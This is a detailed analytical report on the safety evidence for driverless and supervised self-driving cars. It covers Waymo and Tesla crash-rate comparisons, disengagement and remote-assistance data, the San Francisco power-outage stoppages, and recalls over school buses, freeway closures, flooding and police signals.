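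The choice of area can matter just as much. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and its own rate there is 0.67, which is 90 percent lower. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found a human rate of 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise that to about 1.87, making Waymo's rate only 64 percent lower. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer, because for a long time its cars drove mainly in the dense city. But the true reduction depends on how accurately the adjustment for location accounts for the extra danger there.

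Even the number of miles people drive is uncertain. Federal estimates for the San Francisco area rose from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, possibly because of an error or a change in reporting. The number of crashes hardly changed, so the calculated crash rate for human drivers fell by a quarter.

Differences in road type and time of day could also affect the result. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with about 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives more on slow streets than the people in the benchmark do, the lower speeds may explain some of its advantage in severe crashes. But 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that it may do more of its driving at night. Nobody has published the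 mileage by speed limit or hour needed to correct for either difference.

### Minor contacts

In its release for the end of 2025, Waymo said that in 43 percent of its reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. The share was 41 percent in the next release. The figure excludes crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Few people call the police about a scratched bumper, so a raw count of Waymo's reports is a poor comparison with police records. There is no reliable equivalent figure for human drivers, so Waymo's figure can't establish that its crashes are less severe than theirs.

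Crash rates depend heavily on how a crash is defined. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early academic study, used company and state records to compare driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. It found rates of 14 to 64 crashes per million miles across the human and automated groups, while Teoh and colleagues give a police-reported rate of about 4 for human drivers. The San Francisco study included only about a million driverless miles from Waymo, far too few to measure serious crashes.

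Towing is another misleading sign of severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Companies often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even after light damage. Counting every tow as a serious crash made backing collisions' share of serious crashes look ten times as large for automated cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of those backing collisions qualified as serious.

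Waymo's main figures largely avoid this problem by counting injuries and airbag deployments. But they leave out dangerous mistakes that don't cause a collision, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

### Other driverless operators

No other American operator publishes enough mileage for the same test. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report their crashes, but not their miles or whether a driver was on board. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had ten crashes that might have warranted a police report, including those during supervised tests, which could be a very good or very bad record depending on its mileage.

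Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 41 such crashes in driverless operation before it stopped in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. The 2024 comparison used about 750,000 driverless miles that Cruise had reported to California's regulator. Those miles cover a different period and fewer places than the 41 crashes, so dividing the crashes by the miles would not give a valid rate.

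The federal files have so few records from companies other than Waymo that a small filtering choice can remove almost all of them. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered "remote". Jang found that a researcher who accepted only "none" would have 456 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Tesla's published safety figures cannot fill the gap because they mainly concern cars with a supervising driver.

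Baidu's Apollo Go and its competitors also run driverless taxis at a large scale in China. They announce ride counts and distances, but there is no known public record of their individual crashes like the one in the United States, and there are no matching local benchmarks for human drivers. A low crash rate announced by one of these companies could be accurate, but outsiders could not check which crashes the company had counted.

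Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its mileage by month, place and type of operation, and that it record injuries on the scale used in police reports. Researchers could then compare companies directly and notice within months if one fleet's crash rate began to rise.

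## Disengagements, interventions and remote helpers

If a test car needs human help once every thousand miles, its developer can measure that rate to within 20 percent in under 100,000 miles. Measuring a rate of reported crashes equal to that of human drivers with the same precision takes about 51 million miles. Counts of human help are therefore the quickest evidence about a new driving system, but they are harder to interpret than crash counts because each one depends on a person's decision to step in, which may have been unnecessary or too late.

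### California's disengagement reports

A disengagement happens when a person takes over from the automated system during road testing. Since 2014, California has required companies with testing permits to report each year how often and in what circumstances safety drivers took control because of a technology failure or another concern, along with the miles driven. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

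Journalists have often ranked developers by test miles per disengagement. The ranking is unreliable even if every company reports honestly. Suppose two companies test identical cars. One tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, which happens every 1,000 miles. The other tells them to wait until a collision looks likely, which happens every 20,000 miles. The second company appears 20 times better only because it tests in a riskier way.

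Each company also chooses its own roads. A company that tests in roadworks to find faults will record more disengagements than one that tests on quiet streets, and it will probably learn more. The reports cover only driving under testing permits, so a company that moves its most reliable software into commercial service may leave its most experimental versions in the test figures. Miles per disengagement can track one company's progress if its roads and takeover rules stay the same, but outsiders can't easily check whether they have.

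California changed its reporting requirements for self-driving cars in 2026. Companies must now report system failures, vehicle immobilizations and hard braking, and give more information about collisions and miles traveled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The exact requirements depend on the type of permit, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to send a company a notice when they see its car apparently break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

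Most of these events depend less than disengagements do on how readily a safety driver takes over, and they can also happen in driverless cars. They still need interpreting, because braking hard is right for a child but not for a plastic bag.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla's own figures differ more from outside counts than any other company's. Its main driving product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system. In November 2025, Tesla reported that cars using FSD drive about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for American drivers in general. That ratio of about seven matches the "85% less crashes" on a chart that Elon Musk has shown. Tesla's finance chief and board chair have claimed that FSD is ten times safer.

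In a letter published in June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Drawing largely on a Reuters investigation, they object that Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with national crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow, many of which are milder. Federal data on airbag crashes were available. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features.

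The choice of crash measure and comparison group can greatly affect how safe a system appears. For example, suppose airbags deploy in 40 percent of tow-away crashes and newer cars crash 20 percent less often than average. If a system in a newer car has no effect on safety, comparing its airbag crashes with the average driver's tow-away crashes would make it appear about three times safer.

The senators also object that Tesla's count may miss some crashes. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active at impact or within the five seconds before it, whereas the Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over to correct an FSD error and crashes six seconds later, only the federal count would include the crash. Tesla also relies on data that its cars transmit automatically, and a severe crash can destroy the transmitter.

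Tesla has described its five-second rule as conservative because it counts some crashes against the system even though they happened after the driver took over. That is a fair point, and a 30-second window will also include crashes caused entirely by the driver. Tesla could address this by publishing the counts for both windows. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that it can miss events because of poor cellular coverage or damage to a car's communication systems, but nobody outside the company knows how many it misses.

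FSD might still have a real advantage after the comparison is corrected, but outsiders cannot calculate it because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. The letter also repeats stories from former Tesla workers who labeled training video and saw cars hit a concrete wall or nearly strike children. Those clips show that the failures happen but can't be used to estimate how often, since a company has good reason to send its labelers footage of problems.

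### What a supervising driver adds

Even a perfect count of FSD crashes would measure the car and its driver together. Suppose the car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 999 out of 1,000. Together they will crash once every million miles, but without the driver, the car would crash about every 1,000.

Now suppose engineers make the car err a tenth as often, once every 10,000 miles. If the driver grows less attentive and misses one mistake in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the car will still crash once in a million miles. Anyone who looked only at crashes would conclude that the software had not improved, and a company planning to remove the driver would learn almost nothing about how the car would perform alone.

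The drop in attention in this example is invented, but the tendency is well known. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and that operators who rarely take control lose the skill to do it well. A driver who has not intervened for three months is less likely to expect trouble than one who intervenes on every trip, and may be looking at a phone. Supervised driving could therefore be most dangerous when the system is reliable enough for drivers to trust it but still needs them to intervene a few times a year.

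### Intervention logs kept by owners

Tesla does not publish how often FSD drivers intervene, so some owners record it themselves. The best-known collection is the FSD Community Tracker, a website where volunteers enter their miles and disengagements and mark which disengagements they consider critical. The tracker at least counts mistakes by the car that the driver then corrected.

The weakness is that owners choose which trips to log. If they drove 1,000 trips of ten miles each, and 50 of those trips had one intervention, the true figure would be 200 miles per intervention. If they logged every trip without an intervention but only half of the trips with one, the site would show 390 miles. If they logged every trip with an intervention but only a fifth of the rest, it would show 48.

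Volunteers may also be unusually keen owners who know which junctions to avoid, and two of them may disagree on whether a late lane change was critical. The absolute number they report is therefore very weak evidence of reliability, though a large, sudden change between software versions deserves some attention if the same people report it on the same commutes.

### Crashes of Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, comes under the same reporting rules as Waymo. It started in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each accompanied by a human safety monitor, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla calls the service fully autonomous, but its early crash record comes from cars with a person on board who could intervene.

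The 14 crashes occurred over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) compared this with one crash per 500,000 miles for the average American and concluded that the robotaxis crashed eight times as often. EVXL's blog post *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) used Tesla's benchmark of one minor collision per 229,000 miles and concluded that they crashed four times as often. Tesla did not reply to Fortune's request for comment.

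Neither multiple is sound. The 500,000-mile figure is close to the national average distance per crash. As with Waymo, the right comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. That rate is one per 300,000 miles, which reduces the multiple to about five. Human figures also leave out many small bumps. Teoh and colleagues found that only 22 percent of crashes involving earlier driverless and test cars were serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would count, or one per 260,000 miles, which is close to the human rate. The right share is probably higher, because NHTSA had raised its reporting thresholds by the time Tesla started.

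The mileage is an estimate too. Electrek, an electric-car news site, read an earlier total of roughly 500,000 miles from a chart in Tesla's earnings report. Even if 800,000 miles is exactly right, 14 crashes are consistent with a true rate between one per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000 miles.

For most of the first year, only Tesla and NHTSA could read what had happened, because Tesla withheld every crash description as confidential business information. Electrek reports that Tesla was the only operator to do so, and that in May 2026 it released all 17 descriptions filed by then. Electrek judged that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, but found a few worrying. The news site EVwire (2026) reports an average speed of 5.9 mph and no major injuries. Several of the cars were stationary when hit, which lowers the average. Others touched something while parking or in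 a construction zone, and in some cases a safety monitor or remote operator had intervened.

The released descriptions support Tesla's case that the raw count made its cars look worse than they were, so withholding them was a poor idea. A month after their release, Markey and Blumenthal were still objecting to redactions in reports of crashes involving FSD.

The newest figures cover mid-June to mid-July 2026. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) reports two incidents, in both of which a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla. That is a good month, but the headline counts only crashes that the robotaxi caused, whereas human benchmarks include crashes in which the driver was not at fault. If the fleet drove 300,000 miles that month, which is only a guess, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as one crash caused by the robotaxis per 100,000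 miles.

### What remote helpers do

A driverless car has no driver to take over, but it can send a request to a remote helper. In remote assistance, unlike in teleoperation, the helper only gives advice or confirms a plan, and the car still controls its steering and brakes.

Markey wrote to seven American operators in February 2026 to ask how they use remote helpers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, described the usual arrangement in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Its helpers can explain an odd road closure, but they cannot steer, and the truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck has to reach safety on its own, for instance by leaving the freeway. Tesla, by contrast, told Markey that its operators may drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort, to move it out of a bad position without waiting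 for someone to arrive.

Waymo gave the fullest answers. At a Senate hearing on February 4, Peña, its chief safety officer, disclosed that some of its helpers work in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Two weeks later, Waymo told Markey in a letter that about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide, half of them in the United States, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. The helpers wait in a pool to answer questions, such as whether a passenger has left rubbish behind or how to get around an obstacle, and do not watch the cars. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. The team has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, which Waymo says it has used only in training.

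Those numbers give about 43 cars per helper, but many cars are parked or charging at any moment. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At an average of 15 to 25 mph, that means roughly 950 to 1,600 cars are moving at once, or 14 to 23 per helper. One person could not remotely drive that many cars at the same time, which supports Waymo's claim that its cars do the driving.

Waymo refused to reveal how often its cars request remote help, calling the figure a trade secret. Aurora, May Mobility, Tesla and Zoox gave no rate either. May Mobility argued that companies measure these sessions differently, so publishing the numbers could mislead people. Waymo said its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers, which makes the raw count a poor measure of driving ability. Both points are reasonable, and both support adopting a common definition. A regulator could ask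 companies how often a car could not continue until a person replied.

The companies all say their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office questions this in its report on their replies (2026), citing a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car. Wrong answers from remote helpers add a kind of failure that the car would not have alone.

### The San Francisco power cut

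On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal, an ordinary edge case, as a four-way stop, though they sometimes send a remote helper a confirmation request before crossing. During the outage, hundreds of cars encountered this edge case within a few hours.

At 4 p.m., Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), which carries the Chronicle's account. Waymo paused service at about 6 p.m., but at 8:24 p.m. the mayor was still asking whether its cars were off the roads.

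The city's emergency staff also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, their department's director told city supervisors in March. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, found that stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's own crews or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and that first responders moved two by hand.

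Waymo at first refused to tell a state regulator how many times its cars had stopped, but eventually reported 1,593 stoppages. KQED's description suggests that a stoppage meant at least two minutes without moving. Several accounts, including those of KQED and SFCTA, treat 1,593 as the number of cars. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo corrected this, saying that just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., which means many of them stopped more than once.

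Waymo (2025) said three days afterward that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a spike in confirmation requests had caused a backlog. Its staff later told the supervisors that the cars coped well early on and that requests overloaded the system toward evening. CBS News instead attributed the problem to the cars losing their cellular connection, and its *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* quotes an engineering professor who blames rules requiring such a connection. The difference matters because adding remote helpers would not help a car that cannot reach them.

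The public figures allow a rough check of Waymo's explanation. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced one request, all between noon and 6 p.m., Waymo would have received about 1,170 requests an hour. Seventy helpers, working a combined 4,200 minutes an hour, could have spent more than three and a half minutes on each. If half the requests had arrived in a single hour, the helpers would have had 72 seconds for each. Waymo told Markey that its cars normally wait only "a matter of seconds" for an answer.

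So 70 people should have been enough, unless the load was much heavier than one quick question per crossing. Waiting cars may have asked repeatedly, or requests may have peaked very sharply. Perhaps only some of the helpers on duty had the right certification, or fewer were working than in February, and all of them also had other cities to serve. Once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the queue keeps growing because stopped cars block others, which then need help too. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from that day. He warned that a helper who deals with each car separately may struggle to untangle them. Waymo's account is plausible, but confirming it would require minute-by-minute data on the number of requests and the waiting time.

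"Occasionally" also seems too mild, since there was one long stoppage for every four or five dark signals crossed. Some of those cars may have stopped because of traffic, though.

Sharing helpers across a fleet works well when cars need help at unrelated times. If 1,000 cars each need help once an hour for one minute, about 17 helpers are busy on average, and all 70 will practically never be busy at once by chance. But a power cut, an earthquake or a faulty software update can make many cars need help at the same time, enough to occupy every helper. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo could have stopped sending cars into the dark area much sooner. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and reduces the number of available robotaxis when necessary, the sort of safeguard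 Waymo needed that afternoon.

Waymo has since changed how its cars handle dark traffic signals, revised its plans for power cuts and improved its staffing for emergencies. A state law now requires operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. But stalled Waymos contributed to gridlock during the city's July 4 celebrations in 2026, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports. Teaching the cars to cross dark junctions fixes one shared edge case but does little for the next one if the fleet still depends on the same small pool of people.

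### What a useful log would record

An intervention log is good evidence when the company defines an intervention beforehand and keeps to that definition. The log should separate takeovers to avoid a collision from minor events, such as a remote helper checking a messy back seat. It should also include every mile driven with the same software, whether the trip was uneventful or went badly, sorted by road type and weather.

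The hardest part is judging what would have happened without help. Engineers can replay each takeover in a simulator with the software still driving. Waymo published such an analysis in 2020 for about 6.1 million miles of driving, nearly all with a safety driver on board. Its cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and simulation added 29 that drivers had apparently prevented, so counting only the actual contacts would have left out more than half of the total. The results depend on how the simulated traffic reacts, so someone outside the company should review a sample of the cases.

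Suppose a fleet records 100 interventions in 100,000 miles, and reviewers decide that ten of them prevented a collision. Without those interventions, the software would have collided about once every 10,000 miles, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5,400 to 21,000. A company needs this estimate, though it is rough, before it removes the driver, because it describes how the car would perform without human help. For cars that already have no driver, the log should also give the time of each request for help and how long the car waited, because a monthly average would hide an evening like December 20.

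## Recalls and investigations of rare driving failures

Evidence of rare driving failures, including those that cause no collision, comes from recall filings, official investigations, police citations and videos recorded by other people. It can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but it is far more detailed than a table of crashes. In several cases Waymo has explained what its software inferred and why, and later incidents have shown whether the repair worked.

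American law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA of any safety-related defect it finds, even one it has already fixed. Waymo owns its fleet and updates it wirelessly, so its software recalls don't require taking cars to a workshop. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes months after* describes a May 2025 recall over at least seven low-speed crashes in which Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The company had finished updating all 1,212 affected cars in late December 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall.

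Manufacturers report on the recall form what share of the recalled vehicles have the defect. The share may be a few percent for a badly made part. Waymo reported 100 percent in its filings on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones, because all the recalled cars use the same driving system.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street, turned left around the front of a stopped bus and passed close to students getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* cites a media report of that incident as the reason for the federal investigation that began in October.

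The news prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own video. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the footage contained violations going back to the first week of classes in August, though the district's bus drivers had reported none. A district without cameras might never have learned of such violations, but Austin had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News.

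By November 20, Austin ISD had counted 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars, or about 1.5 a week. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, describes a car that drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

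Waymo traced the behavior to one of its own software updates, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to clear the way for buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could incorrectly determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. Waymo sent out a correction between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall of 3,067 cars in December.

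That update probably doesn't explain every violation. Austin's first cases came before most of the fleet had it, and Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta had counted nine violations dating back to May 2025. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, all between September 25 and November 14. If some of the other violations had a different cause, fixing this defect would not have prevented them.

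Five of Austin's 19 violations happened after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the correction, which took until November 17 to reach the whole fleet. That delay cannot explain a December 1 incident in which a Waymo passed a bus that had stood with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Four days later, Waymo announced the recall but said its fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service around school hours, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

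Austin's total had reached 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five more in eight weeks, or about one per school week if three of those weeks were holidays. Even if the old rate of 1.5 a week had not changed, there would be about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer violations in five school weeks. The Austin figures therefore show no clear improvement in the first two months.

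One of the January violations was unrelated to the repaired defect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and issues recommendations, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The companies had told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car acted on a wrong answer about a bus it had already stopped for. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

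The NTSB later added a March 25 violation to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a repair worked, into 2,895 Waymo cars. It had found that most of the school bus incidents it knew of happened after November 17, 2025, when every car had received the repair. The blog Bot Mutiny notes that the total number of incidents is not public (*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

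The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was longer. Suppose the defect was active for nine school weeks before the repair and NHTSA counted incidents for 25 school weeks after it. If the repair had halved the weekly rate, 58 percent of the incidents would still have come after it. But any illegal pass by an updated car shows that the repair was incomplete.

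Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. At 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have had about 30 violations in the 20 or so school weeks between late March and early November. Zero violations in that period would therefore be strong evidence that some later change worked. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it, so the lack of citations is more convincing evidence in Austin, where every bus has a camera, than in cities where few buses do.

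### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis began using California freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction.

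Elliot Slade, a passenger on one construction-zone trip that month, said the car sped up while police chased it. He remembered thinking, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo," according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Waymo stopped freeway service the day after the Bay Area incidents and recalled 3,871 cars in June. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company gives two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which Waymo does not identify. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities, made cars slow down if they detected they might be in a construction zone, and gave remote helpers more ways to assist. Cars began returning to freeways on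 June 25, and all driverless cars had the update by June 29.

The problem came back in the fall. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car website AutoSpies, summarizes the company's latest filings and reports eight closed-lane incidents involving Waymo's cars between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes two episodes that California's regulator singled out. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

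On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, even for testing, and called them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the latest incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over earlier ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban remains until Waymo shows that its repairs work. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets but continued some freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

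On November 19, Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 cars. In late November it had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as a temporary measure. Andrew Hawkins, The Verge's transportation editor, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that Waymo had already updated its fleet to address the problems behind the freeway ban. But The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, another Reuters report, states that the finished update concerned officers directing traffic at intersections.

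Hawkins also explained that freeways are harder than city streets because a car at high speed has less room to correct a mistake, and remote help may arrive too late. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1,000 feet in the ten seconds a helper might take to answer.

### A flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as its cars slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads.

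Waymo responded the same day by restricting service at times and places with a higher flood risk, using weather rules and changes to its maps. These interim restrictions did not improve the cars' ability to handle a flood, so their success depended on predicting where water would collect. Waymo then recalled 3,791 cars. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it reminded Waymo that the company still had to describe a final remedy.

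### An officer hidden from view

On May 8, 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection signaled a Waymo to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies' summary of the recall filing, passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. The intersection looked clear, so the Waymo moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report that Waymo filed in May, apparently about the same crash, although the copy omits the exact day. It describes an 8 mph collision in Austin with another car that an officer had directed into the intersection, with no reported injuries. Waymo's report mentions the officers but not that one had told Waymo's car to stop, so anyone who read only that report would miss the main mistake.

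Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on November 6, which is too recent to tell whether the correction works. It also covers only one of the ways police control traffic. On the day Waymo finished the update, one of its cars tried to pass the patrol cars on Interstate 280.

### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a 9-year-old girl got out of a car near a Santa Monica elementary school and ran into the road between two vehicles. An empty Waymo traveling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She walked to the curb and reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

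According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction* (2026), Waymo says the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact and that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl faster. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph removes about seven-eighths of a car's kinetic energy, so the braking probably made her injuries much less severe. The NTSB's preliminary report does not confirm the impact speed.

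The comparison also depends on how fast the human driver would have approached. A careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars might have driven slower than 17 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car traveling at just under 16 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9), so a car driving at the school zone's 15 mph could have stopped in time. This calculation is rough because a slower car would also have reached that spot later.

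Federal investigators are asking about this earlier part of the drive. NHTSA's investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), examines whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school during drop-off hours. The NTSB is also investigating and has not yet announced a probable cause. Unlike the other cases, this one has not led to a recall or an acknowledged defect.

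### Cruise's crash in 2023

Emergency maneuvers can fail, just as ordinary driving can. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*.

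Cruise recalled 950 cars and said the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the car's side. The car therefore tried to pull out of traffic, which makes sense after a side impact but was the wrong response with a person under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

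### How the failures arise

In most of these cases, the car detected the important object and then made a bad decision. It stopped for the school bus, slowed for the water and obeyed the officer while it could see him. Better cameras would not have prevented those errors. A simulator that gives the software perfect knowledge of its surroundings could have exposed them, but only if someone had thought to simulate those situations.

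Several errors came from applying a sensible rule in the wrong situation. A car should clear the way for a bus, except when the bus has stopped to load children. It should avoid hazards on a freeway, but not by entering a lane where people are working. Engineers can test each rule separately and still miss a conflict between two of them. The August 2025 release changed a prediction method and exposed such a conflict with the existing rule about clearing the way.

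In the officer's case, the car failed to retain the signal to stop. A car can usually decide whether to go from the current state of the road, but an officer's signal still applies after a truck hides the officer. The car has to retain that signal until the officer gives a new one or someone else takes control of the intersection. Testers would not find this fault if they kept the officer in view throughout.

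A repair can also be too narrow. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo concentrated on freeway closures, many of them planned. The next group of cars entered closed lanes by driving between cones. Even after the wider repair in June, cars entered closed lanes again in the fall. The same problem, a lane that is on the map but closed to traffic, kept appearing in forms that the last repair did not cover. Planning software developed for research had the same trouble in simulated roadworks.

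Waymo's cars share their software, so several can fail in the same way at the same place. The 13 incidents behind the June recall happened on only three dates. If the incidents were independent, a count of 13 would fit a true average of about 7 to 22 over the same amount of driving, roughly a threefold range. If each date was one event that caught several cars, the count is three, which fits an average of 0.6 to 8.8, a fourteenfold range. In that case, the failure rate is much less certain than a count of 13 would suggest.

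Human drivers also make the same mistakes at a confusing junction, but thousands of them don't pick up a new bad habit at once, as cars that share software can. Waymo's August release spread the school bus defect through most of its fleet within weeks. A good repair can reach every car just as quickly, whereas each human driver has to learn separately what an officer's signal means.

### Why average crash rates can stay low

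Waymo's injury crash rate is far below its human benchmark, and these failures are consistent with that. None of the school bus violations or freeway incursions in the recall filings led to a collision. The published comparison also excludes freeways, so an injury in a closed freeway lane would not have changed it.

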